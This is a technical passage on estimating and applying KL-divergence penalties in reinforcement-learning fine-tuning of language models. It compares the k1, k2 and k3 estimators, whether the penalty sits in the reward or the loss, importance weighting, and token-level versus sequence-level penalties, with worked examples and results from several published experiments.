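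Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. With the distributions further apart and a true KL of 0.5, k3 lost most of its advantage. Its standard deviation was 1.7 times the true value, against 2 times for k1, and k2's bias rose to 25%.

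Yao and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers used k1 and *DeepSeekMath* used k3. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) attributes the common preference for k3 to its lower variance, though k3's gradient is a biased estimate of the reverse KL gradient. The choice hardly matters if a developer only wants to monitor the divergence during a run. The standard error of the average over 1,000 independent positions like the one in the table would be 0.017 for k1 and 0.011 for k3.

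### When k3 has a heavy tail

k3 has a term linear in r, so it can become very large when the reference model gives a token much more probability than the policy does. If the policy gives a token 100 times the reference model's probability, k1 is 4.6 and k3 is 3.6. If the reference model gives the token 100 times the policy's probability, k1 is −4.6 and k3 is 94.4. The policy seldom samples such tokens, because the expected value of r under the policy is 1, but the few it does sample can strongly affect the average of k3.

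Suppose training has pushed a token's probability down to one in a million, while the reference model still gives it 0.1. That token contributes 0.1 nats to k3's average. Nearly every batch will miss the token and give an estimate about 0.1 nats too low, while the rare batch that contains it will include a value of about 100,000. The same token changes k1's average by only about 0.00001 nats. So k3 is steadier than k1 when the policy is near the reference model, but it can become much worse than k1 once the policy has nearly eliminated a token the reference model often produces.

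Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed the problem in GPT-2. Their reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. They trained the policy to write positive reviews using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the plain log-ratio gave a KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the k3 formula gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The worst values came from negative reviews, which the policy now seldom wrote but to which the reference model assigned fairly high probability.

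Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall of 0.48 nats to numerical instability in computing r, but too few samples would also produce a shortfall. The two estimates differ only by the average of r − 1, so r must have averaged 0.52 in their samples instead of 1, as happens when the samples miss the rare, very large ratios. When they tuned λ on 1,000 samples, the bias disappeared, but the estimate was no steadier than the plain log-ratio.

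This result is about whole responses, but GRPO applies k3 to one token at a time. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a hundred tokens with an r of only 1.1 each give a response ratio of nearly 14,000. The experiment is a strong reason not to put whole-response ratios into k3, but it is much weaker evidence against the per-token version, which has a heavy tail only where individual tokens have become very improbable.

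### Text from an older policy

The proofs that k1 and k3 are unbiased hold only when the text is sampled from the current policy. PPO and GRPO take several update steps on each batch, so after the first step the text comes from a slightly older policy. If the older policy in the three-token example had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, k1 would average 0.05 over its samples and k3 would average 0.29, while the current policy's KL is 0.203. A larger batch would not correct these errors.

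According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 over text from any other source is still a non-negative measure of difference, but it estimates neither the reverse nor the forward KL. The same problem arises if the sampler sharpens the distribution or excludes improbable tokens while the trainer scores the text with the unmodified probabilities.

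The standard correction multiplies each token's estimate by an *importance weight*, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. In the example the weights are 1.14, 0.75 and 0.50, and applying them brings both averages back to 0.203. This corrects for the choice of token at each position, but the preceding text still comes from the older policy. Correcting for that too would require multiplying together the weights of all the earlier tokens, and this product can be as unstable as the response ratios above.

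### Summing over the whole vocabulary

Both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a trainer can calculate the token KL at each position exactly by summing over the vocabulary. This sum doesn't depend on which token the policy drew, so it needs no importance weight for the token at that position. In the three-token example, it is always 0.203. Some randomness remains in a full response because the sampled tokens determine which contexts the trainer evaluates.

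Amini and colleagues add these exact sums along each sampled response. They call the result a *Rao-Blackwellised* estimate, after a theorem that averaging an estimate over part of its randomness can't increase its variance. It is unbiased and never negative. In the film-review experiment it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the plain log-ratio, so it needed about half as many responses for the same precision. With ten samples per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.05.

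They also state as a theorem that, over whole responses, the sum of exact token KLs never has higher variance than the plain log-ratio. This is true at a single position, given the text so far. It can fail for whole responses, because a noisy log-ratio early in the text may cancel a difference later on. Suppose the policy opens with "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. After "yes" both models always stop. After "no" the policy always stops, but the reference model stops only a quarter of the time. The reference model then gives each of the policy's two responses a probability of 0.2, so the plain log-ratio is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.916, for both and has zero variance. The sum of exact token KLs also averages 0.916, but it is 0.223 for "yes" and 1.609 for "no". Such cancellation is probably rare in real text, and in the GPT-2 measurements the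 exact KLs had the lower variance.

A steadier estimate seems to have helped in training too. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each method, at β values from 0.01 to 0.1, using the matching estimate of the gradient. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellised runs. However, the experiment used a small model on an easy task, with a sentiment classifier as the reward.

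Amini and colleagues say their method adds no computational overhead, since the sum takes little computation compared with producing the probabilities. However, storing the probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes much more memory than storing only those of the sampled tokens. Modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. At 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a response of 4,096 tokens needs about 1.2 gigabytes for each model, while the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens alone take 8 kilobytes.

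### Summing over the most probable tokens

Most of those stored probabilities are close to zero. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, therefore calculate the sum exactly for only the k most probable tokens and estimate the rest from a sample. (This k is a count and has nothing to do with the names k1, k2 and k3.) For reverse KL the procedure at each position is:

1. Take the k tokens to which the policy gives the highest probability, and add up π(v) · log[π(v)/π_ref(v)] over them.
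2. Draw one extra token from the remaining vocabulary, in proportion to the policy's probabilities.
3. Multiply that token's log-ratio by the total probability of the remaining vocabulary, and add the result to the sum.

In the three-token example with k = 1, token A contributes 0.376. Tokens B and C have a total probability of 0.20. The extra draw is B with probability 0.75, which adds 0.20 × (−0.693) = −0.139, and C with probability 0.25, which adds −0.277. The estimate is therefore either 0.237 or 0.099, with an average of 0.203.

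| Estimate in the three-token example | Average | Standard deviation | Probabilities kept per position, in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.203 | 0.55 | 1 |
| k3 | 0.203 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top token only | 0.376 | 0 | k |
| Top token, plus the token in the response if it is another one | 0.203 | 0.37 | k + 1 |
| Top token, plus an extra draw | 0.203 | 0.06 | k + 1 |
| Full vocabulary | 0.203 | 0 | the whole vocabulary |

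The extra draw makes a big difference because the token already in the response, which could serve the same purpose, usually belongs to the top k and then gives no information about the remaining tokens. Zhang and Ba prove that their estimate is unbiased for any k and that its variance is never higher than that of the plain log-ratio under the same sampling distribution. Their proof covers a single position with the earlier text fixed, so the yes-or-no example doesn't contradict it.

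Leaving out the tokens outside the top k biases the estimate, severely when k = 1. With a larger k, the bias may not matter. Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine, with a reference model that slowly follows the policy. With k = 32 and a forward KL penalty, the average score on seven question sets was 42.3% with the extra sampled token and 42.2% without it. At this k, the stored probabilities for a 4,096-token response take less than a megabyte, even with their token IDs.

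The same setup with k3 scored 34.8%, so using more of the distribution appears to raise the score by several points. But the direction of the divergence complicates the comparison, because the top-32 estimate of reverse KL, without an added entropy term, scored only 36.4%. A more precise estimate of reverse KL therefore did not by itself produce most of the improvement.

### Disagreement between sampling and training software

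All of these estimates assume that a model gives a token one probability. But developers usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and update the weights with another, such as Megatron or FSDP. The two can give different log-probabilities for the same token, even with the same weights. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) traces this difference to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the terms, and the two programs split up and order their sums differently.

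*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the two programs computed almost identical log-probabilities for most tokens in a sentence generated by Qwen3-8B, but disagreed at one position about which token was most probable. In the paper's GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap was small in every batch, while the largest gaps were close to 1 nat.

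If the trainer takes the policy's log-probabilities from the sampling program and the reference model's from the training program, the estimates can be nonzero even while the two models are identical and the true divergence is zero. When the two log-probabilities for a token differ by 1 nat, k1 is +1 or −1 and k3 is 0.37 or 0.72, respectively. Errors in k1 can cancel across tokens, but k3 is never negative, so its errors add up. The effect is tiny for ordinary tokens, since a gap of 0.01 nats adds only 0.00005 to k3. Scoring both models with the training program avoids the false divergence at the start, but the tokens still come from a slightly different distribution, so k1 and k3 are no longer exactly unbiased.

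The mismatch can also damage training directly. The team that made the Qwen3 measurements built VeXact, a sampling program whose log-probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. They used it to train the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems with a basic policy-gradient method. With ordinary vLLM sampling, the training reward reached 0.574, began to fall after step 280, and ended at 0.255. With matched sampling, it reached 0.753. Jiang and the SkyRL team removed the mismatch for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and saw no meaningful gain in reward, while each step took 25% longer. Their run lasted only 50 steps, too short to show a decline that begins after several hundred.

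An average KL may not reveal a problem caused by mismatched software. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B with such a mismatch, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. Throughout that decline, the batch averages of k1 and k3 stayed close to those of the matched run. These averages were measured against the previous policy, not a frozen reference model.

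## Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A trainer can use an estimate of the divergence in two ways. With the *penalty in the reward*, it treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts β times that number from the reward. With the *penalty in the loss*, it adds β times the estimate to the training loss and differentiates the estimate's formula directly. InstructGPT was trained with k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The choice changes the direction in which the penalty pushes the weights. One combination of estimator and placement has no effect on average, and another pushes the policy away from the reference model.

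### The two parts of the gradient

The weights affect the reverse KL in two ways. They determine how often the policy picks each token, and they also appear inside the log-ratio. If f(v) is an unbiased estimate of the token KL based on the sampled token v, the product rule gives

∇KL = E[f(v) · ∇ log π(v)] + E[∇f(v)]

where E is the average over tokens sampled from the policy. The term with ∇ log π(v) accounts for the sampling and is called the *score-function* part. The term with ∇f(v) accounts for the formula and is called the *path-wise* part. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, state this as a general theorem about averages whose sampling distribution depends on the weights.

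The gradient of the expected penalty has two parts, and each placement keeps only one. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by ∇ log π and treats the reward as a constant, so a penalty in the reward contributes only the score-function part. Automatic differentiation works on tokens the policy has already sampled and doesn't account for how the weights affected the sampling, so a penalty in the loss contributes only the path-wise part. Because of the missing part, an estimate of the KL can have the right average and still produce the wrong gradient.

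The table shows the size of the effect in the three-token example, where the policy's probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the reference model's are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the reverse KL is 0.203 nats. It gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to each token's *logit*, the score a language model computes for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. Training subtracts the gradient, so a positive entry lowers a token's probability relative to the others. The last column gives the reverse KL after one such step of size 1.

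| Estimate and placement | A | B | C | Reverse KL after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.136 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.136 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.113 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.229 |

The true gradient of the reverse KL is (0.21, −0.13, −0.08). It lowers A, which the policy overuses, and raises B and C.

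### The combinations one by one

For k1, the path-wise part averages to zero. The reference model's log-probability doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so ∇k1 is just ∇ log π(v), and its average is

Σ π(v) · ∇ log π(v) = Σ ∇π(v) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The score-function part is then the whole gradient, which is why k1 in the reward is correct. With k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient altogether. Individual samples still move the weights. In the example, a sample of A pushes A's logit down by 0.2β, and a sample of B or C pushes it up by 0.8β. These pushes cancel over many samples, but in any one batch they add noise.

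Differentiating k2, which is half the squared log-ratio, gives the log-ratio times ∇ log π(v). This is the same term that k1 contributes when it is in the reward. So k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient at this position, although its estimate of the divergence was 15% too low.

The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) · ∇ log π(v), with r again the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The 1 averages out, as with k1. Since π(v) · r equals π_ref(v), the rest becomes

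−Σ π_ref(v) · ∇ log π(v) = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. On the logits it is simply the policy's probability minus the reference model's, which gives 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for A. GRPO's penalty therefore pulls each next-token distribution toward the reference model along the forward KL, even though k3 is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. (Some papers swap the names and call this direction "reverse".)

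*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes this regularising effect as incidental. It comes entirely from the r − 1 term that Schulman added to k1 to reduce variance. Weighting that term by λ leaves the estimate unbiased for every λ, but it also multiplies the pull toward the reference model by λ, so the pull vanishes at λ = 0.

With k3 in the reward, the average gradient is the true reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. For A that is 0.21 − 0.30, or −0.09, so training makes A still more probable. This happens because k3 is never negative. A token that has become rarer under the policy than under the reference model should get a bonus, and k1 gives it one by going negative. But k3 gives token C the largest penalty of the three, 1.61, and the update makes C rarer still. As C becomes rarer, its k3 value grows, which reinforces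 the error. Putting k2 in the reward has the same fault because it is never negative either.

Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss supplies the half of the gradient that each placement omits on its own. In the example, the two halves for one logit are −0.09 + 0.30 = 0.21, and those for the other two logits add up in the same way.

### How the pull depends on the token

Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss multiply ∇ log π(v) by a coefficient, which is −log r for k1 and 1 − r for k3, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The two coefficients are nearly equal when the models give the token similar probabilities. If the policy gives the token 100 times the reference model's probability, they are 4.6 and 0.99. If the reference model gives it 100 times the policy's probability, they are −4.6 and −99. The restraint from k3 therefore levels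 off for tokens the policy has made much more likely and becomes extreme for tokens it has nearly dropped.

In the earlier example about the sky, one policy gives "purple" a probability of 0.50, against the reference model's 0.01. The average gradient on the logit of "purple" is 1.15 with the reverse KL and 0.49 with k3 in the loss. For the policy that has almost stopped producing "cloudy", the gradients on that word's logit are −0.05 and −0.48, so k3 in the loss pushes the logit back up about ten times as strongly. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient on any logit is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, however low the reference model's probability for the token.

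Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, argue that developers adopted k3 because it estimates the KL value well, and wrongly assumed that this would make it a good loss. Its low variance as an estimate doesn't give it a low-variance gradient. Near the reference model, 1 − r is about equal to the log-ratio and so just as noisy, and further away it is noisier. In the three-token example, the standard deviations are 0.84 for 1 − r and 0.55 for the log-ratio. Liu and colleagues also point to an alternative, the penalty used for the language model MiniMax-01, which multiplies ∇ log π(v) by π(v) − π_ref(v), a number that always lies between −1 and 1.

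Changing the penalty's gradient also changes what the policy converges to. When the policy makes a single choice, putting k3 in the loss leads it to the optimum under a forward-KL penalty. In the earlier three-response example at β = 0.25, that optimum gave the wrong answer more probability than the reverse-KL optimum did. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a simulated problem with 100 possible actions. With the correct gradient, the policy got closer to the reverse-KL optimum as they increased the number of samples per update. With k3 in the loss, it stopped getting closer to that optimum but kept getting closer to the forward-KL optimum.

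### Training runs on mathematics

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the most direct test of the four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (reward or loss). The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, rewarding correct final answers. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, used the starting model as the reference, and updated each model only on text it had just generated. They optimised with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

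| Combination | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Stable at 0.05, unstable at 1 | Unstable except at 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The paper's text and a figure caption conflict on how Qwen behaved with k1 in the loss at the middle values of β. When those runs were stable, they performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected from the mathematics. Every run with k3 in the reward collapsed, which fits the feedback described above, though the team attributes the collapses more generally to the high bias and variance of the resulting gradient.

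Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. The team tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems, counted as in-domain, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, counted as out-of-domain. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss was 6.21% in-domain and 19.06% out-of-domain. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% in-domain and 3.65% out-of-domain. Because Qwen gained more out-of-domain and Llama gained more in-domain, the results don't show that the correct gradient is especially good for generalisation.

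The same β can also constrain the policy by different amounts under the two combinations. The policy trained with k3 in the loss had a lower forward KL from the reference model, as expected from a forward-KL penalty, and the policy trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy. The team says that neither difference explains the gap in scores. Since lower values of β gave better scores under both combinations, some of the gap could come from how strongly each penalty constrained the policy rather than from the direction of its gradient.

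In a smaller experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss. On the evaluation tasks, every version with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. Among the unbiased versions, k1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. So k3 caused a collapse when used only in the reward and did worse than k1 in the reward when used only in the loss, but it worked well in both places, where the two incorrect gradients add up to the correct one. This is hard to explain by a general defect of k3, and it is the best evidence in the paper that gradient bias itself matters.

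The penalty may not be worth using. When the team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did better than the runs with β at 0.1.

Liu and colleagues found an even larger drop in performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, again using only fresh text, and placed k1, k2 or k3 in the loss. Their β was 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The table gives average scores in percent.

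| Penalty in the loss | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The k1 results again resemble those from training with no penalty. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter model drifted further from the reference model with k1 than with no penalty, presumably because of the added noise. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with k3 and its reward varied less, but its average scores were slightly lower in all four columns. Much of the reduction in general reasoning scores may occur because the penalty keeps the model from learning to answer in the expected form. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model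 scored 18.2% on the multiple-choice science test ARC-Challenge, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Liu and colleagues recommend k2 over k3 because it follows the intended objective and makes training more stable. Their benchmark scores don't show that k2 produces a better model at this β. The scores also don't contradict the results in *A Comedy of Estimators*, because a penalty that holds the policy closer to the reference model will lower scores wherever that model is weak. Comparing k2 and k3 at equal divergence would be more informative than comparing them at equal β.

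Tang and Munos made that comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH, plotting reward against the sequence KL from the reference model. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. With k1 in the loss, the policy reached the same reward only at a higher KL. They suggest that the first two curves were similar because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal, and that longer runs might separate them.

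### Scaling the reward after adding the penalty

Moving GRPO's penalty from the loss to the reward means the penalty is normalized along with the rest of the reward, which the gradient formulas don't show. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can turn negligible differences into large ones. For example, four rewards that alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001 become advantages of about −0.87 and +0.87.

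A penalty in the reward can create such groups regularly. When every answer to a question is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty. These differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to β, so dividing one by the other cancels β. The penalty then pushes the policy as hard at β = 0.001 as at β = 1. The runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* avoided this because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues suggest a lower limit on the standard deviation, for example 0.1, which would keep the push small when β is small.

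Because GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, it divides only the task reward by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 64 is right, the standard deviation is about 0.12, and dividing by it makes the reward about eight times as large relative to the penalty. The same β then restrains the policy much less on that question than on one it answers correctly half the time.

### Importance weights for text from an older policy

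All the gradients so far assume text sampled from the current model. When PPO or GRPO takes several steps on a batch, each token's contribution needs the importance weight w described earlier. PPO's formula already applies w to the reward, so a penalty in the reward is weighted too. GRPO's formula applies w to the reward term but not to k3. Zhang and colleagues identify this omission as an error and multiply k3 by w.

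Liu and colleagues also propose a weight, but they use it differently. They first convert a penalty in the loss into the number that multiplies ∇ log π(v), which is 1 − r for k3 and the log-ratio for k2. They hold this number fixed and then apply PPO's weight and clipping to it. For k3, that gives the forward-KL gradient on stale text. Zhang and colleagues leave both w and k3 open to differentiation, which gives

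∇(w · k3) = w · [k3 · ∇ log π(v) + ∇k3]

The bracketed terms are the score-function and path-wise parts of the gradient, which together give the reverse-KL gradient. This version of the weight corrects GRPO's gradient even on fresh text, because w equals 1 there but its gradient isn't zero.

The table continues the three-token example with text from an older policy whose probabilities were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. It ignores clipping.

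| Penalty on older text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, no weight | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| k1 in the reward, PPO's weight | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| k1 in the loss, no weight | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| k3 in the loss, no weight, as in GRPO | 0.45 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| k3 in the loss, fixed weight | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| k3 in the loss, differentiated weight | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

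With k1 in the loss, the gradient no longer averages to zero. Its average equals the older policy's probabilities minus the current ones, so the update keeps pushing the policy in the direction it has moved since the older version generated the text. This average still doesn't depend on the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that the instabilities from k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were worse with several steps per batch. With k1 in the reward, a Qwen2.5-7B run that split each batch of 1,024 into four updates remained stable.

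PPO's clipping also affects the two placements differently. When the penalty is in the reward, clipping a token removes both its reward and its penalty from the gradient. When the penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, clipping removes only the reward term, and the penalty still pulls the token toward the reference model. Liu and colleagues suggest separate clipping limits for the reward and the penalty, so that a developer can allow larger updates from the reward while limiting those from the penalty.

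The published results give little evidence of how much the weights in the corrected KL term help on their own, because Zhang and colleagues' method also uses a new form of clipping and regularly replaces the reference model with a newer policy. They report that the full method beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, by up to 6 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of competition problems. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, it reached 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model.

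### The penalty in asynchronous training

Large training runs often generate text and update the weights on separate machines at the same time. This *asynchronous* training keeps both groups of machines busy, but each batch of text then comes from a policy several updates old.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested this setting with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training ran for up to 350 steps at β = 0.005, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how many updates the text may lag behind the model. Runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stayed stable, while runs with no penalty, k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

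The penalty thus clearly helped here, unlike in the program-prediction experiment with fresh text. A small β was enough, which suggests that the penalty mainly kept the policy from drifting too far when trained on outdated text. Two of the four combinations worked even though none has an unbiased gradient in this setting, so the result doesn't show that an unbiased gradient is necessary.

There is a reason to expect k1 in the reward to tolerate old text better than k3 in the loss. At the reverse-KL optimum, π* equals π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, with r here the reward. Rearranging gives

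r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = β log Z

The left side is the reward minus the k1 penalty for a whole response, and the right side is the same for every response to a prompt. All the advantages are therefore zero at the optimum, whichever policy generated the text. Stale samples can make convergence slower or noisier, but they don't move the optimum as long as the trainer recalculates the log-ratio with the current weights. Tang and Munos make the related point that, for text from another policy, the squared log-ratio of the whole response is the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With k3 in the loss, the point where the reward and the penalty balance depends on which policy generated the samples.

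### Sequence KL or token KL as the target

Some of the disagreement over the right fix comes from different targets. Tang and Munos and *A Comedy of Estimators* target the sequence KL, under which a token should be penalized both for its own log-ratio and for leading to later text on which the two models disagree. With k1 in the reward, each token can receive the penalties of all the tokens that follow it, so the gradient includes the effect on later text. A penalty in the loss omits this effect because it differentiates each token's term separately, so k2 in the loss is only partly correct by this standard. With k3 in the loss, the target is not even the forward sequence KL, because the policy, not the reference model, generated the text before each token.

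Liu and colleagues call k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss equivalent, but they treat a whole response as a single action, so the proof covers k2 only if the trainer sums the log-ratios of the tokens before squaring. For a response of two tokens with log-ratios d₁ and d₂, half the squared sum is d₁²/2 + d₂²/2 + d₁d₂. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately omits the d₁d₂ term, which links the choice of the first token to the divergence at the second.

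The correct importance weights also depend on whether the penalty is the token KL or the sequence KL. The correction that Zhang and colleagues propose for GRPO uses one weight per token, which is correct for the token KL in a given context. An exact correction for the sequence KL would need the product of the weights over the whole response, which is unstable, so trainers use token weights despite some bias.

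Tang and Munos tested how much the target matters when the two models start far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on MATH prompts, with the penalty as the only reward, and tracked the sequence-level reverse KL. With k3 in the loss, it hardly fell. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, especially with variance reduction. The test favours methods that minimise reverse KL, and a forward-KL method might have done better on another measure. But a developer who wants a low reverse KL evidently can't rely on k3 in the loss when the models start this far apart.

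Tang and Munos therefore regard k3 in the loss as a bug. Zhang and colleagues list forward and reverse KL as alternative designs, each with a matching loss. Forward KL is a legitimate penalty, so the practical mistake is describing the objective as reverse KL while training on something else. A developer who does this will choose β with the wrong optimum in mind.

The mismatch is easy to introduce. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes a method for training small models to answer questions in one language from passages in English. Its stated objective combines a reward with a reverse-KL penalty toward a larger frozen teacher, but the implementation differentiates a "low-variance sampled-token estimator" in the loss. If that estimator is k3, as the description suggests, the penalty follows the forward KL at each token. One pairing has a 3-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter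 teacher, which probably differ enough at the start for the choice to matter.

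## Adding up token penalties across a response and a batch

A 1,000-token response gives the trainer 1,000 KL estimates, and a batch can contain hundreds of responses. How the trainer combines these estimates determines whether an early token is penalised for the text it leads to. It also affects how much each token in a long response counts, and therefore how strong a penalty a given β produces.

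### The chain rule

Write dₜ for the log-ratio of the token at position t. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio of the whole response is a sum:

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

The sequence KL is the average of this sum over responses that the policy writes. To average a single dₜ, first hold the context cₜ fixed and average over the next token. By definition, this gives the token KL at that context. Then average over all the contexts that the policy reaches at position t. Doing this for every position gives the chain rule:

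sequence KL = E[KL(c₁) + KL(c₂) + … + KL(c_T)]

where KL(cₜ) is the token KL at context cₜ. The rule also covers responses of different lengths, because the marker that ends a response is itself a token and the positions after it add nothing.

### Why the gradients differ

A penalty that treats each position separately leaves out each token's effect on later text. Writing out the gradient shows which terms are missing.

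The full gradient starts as the response's total log-ratio multiplied by the sum of ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ) over its tokens. Many of the resulting products average to zero. When the policy draws token t, the earlier log-ratios are already fixed, and ∇ log π averages to zero over the possible tokens. Only the current and later log-ratios remain:

sequence-level gradient = E[Σ (dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T) · ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ)]

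token-level gradient = E[Σ dₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ)]

Tang and Munos call the token-level version a partial gradient. Summing over the whole vocabulary makes the KL at each token exact, but it doesn't restore the terms missing from the gradient. Importance weights don't restore them either, since they only correct for which policy generated the text.

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the policy and the reference model both give each a probability of one half. After A, the models agree about the second token. After B, the KL divergence between their second-token distributions is 2 nats. The sequence KL is 1 nat, because B occurs half the time.

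The first token's log-ratio is zero for both A and B, so the token-level gradient on that choice is zero. The sequence-level gradient also includes the second log-ratio, which averages 0 after A and 2 after B. This gives a gradient of −0.5 on A's logit and +0.5 on B's. A gradient descent step of size 1 on these logits lowers B's probability from 0.50 to 0.27. The sequence KL falls from 1 nat to 0.65, even though the policy's first-token probabilities now differ from the reference model's.

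A token-level penalty still pulls the second token back toward the reference model after B. Without a reward, the policy would end up matching the reference model under either gradient. The results differ lastingly when the reward keeps the second token's distribution away from the reference. Suppose the divergence after B stays at 2 nats, β is 0.1, and responses that start with B earn 0.15 more reward on average. The penalty on the later divergence is 0.2, which outweighs the gain, so the best probability for B under the sequence-level penalty is 0.38. The token-level penalty leaves that 0.2 out of the first token's gradient, and B settles at 0.82.

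### Whether the later terms help

For long chains of reasoning, Zhang and Ba argue that the later terms don't help and that developers should use token KL. One plausible reason is that a token that opens an unusual but correct derivation would be penalised for the divergence of the whole derivation. Another is that the later terms are noisy. If log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum of 1,000 of them has a standard deviation of about 9.5, and this sum multiplies the gradient of a single early token.

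Their experimental evidence is weak, however. In the search-engine test described earlier, token KL with a moving reference model scored 34.8%, against 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP, an existing method that combines a moving reference model with sequence KL, scored 10.6%. But WARP is a different training algorithm, so the low score may have little to do with how it adds up the penalty.

Other results favour the sequence-level gradient. It did best in the distillation test by Tang and Munos described earlier, where they tried two ways of reducing its noise. One drops the log-ratios of earlier tokens from each token's gradient term, which removes almost half of the products in the sum. The other subtracts the average total log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss, but this is weaker evidence because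 the comparison also changed the direction of the KL.

### Future-KL regularisation

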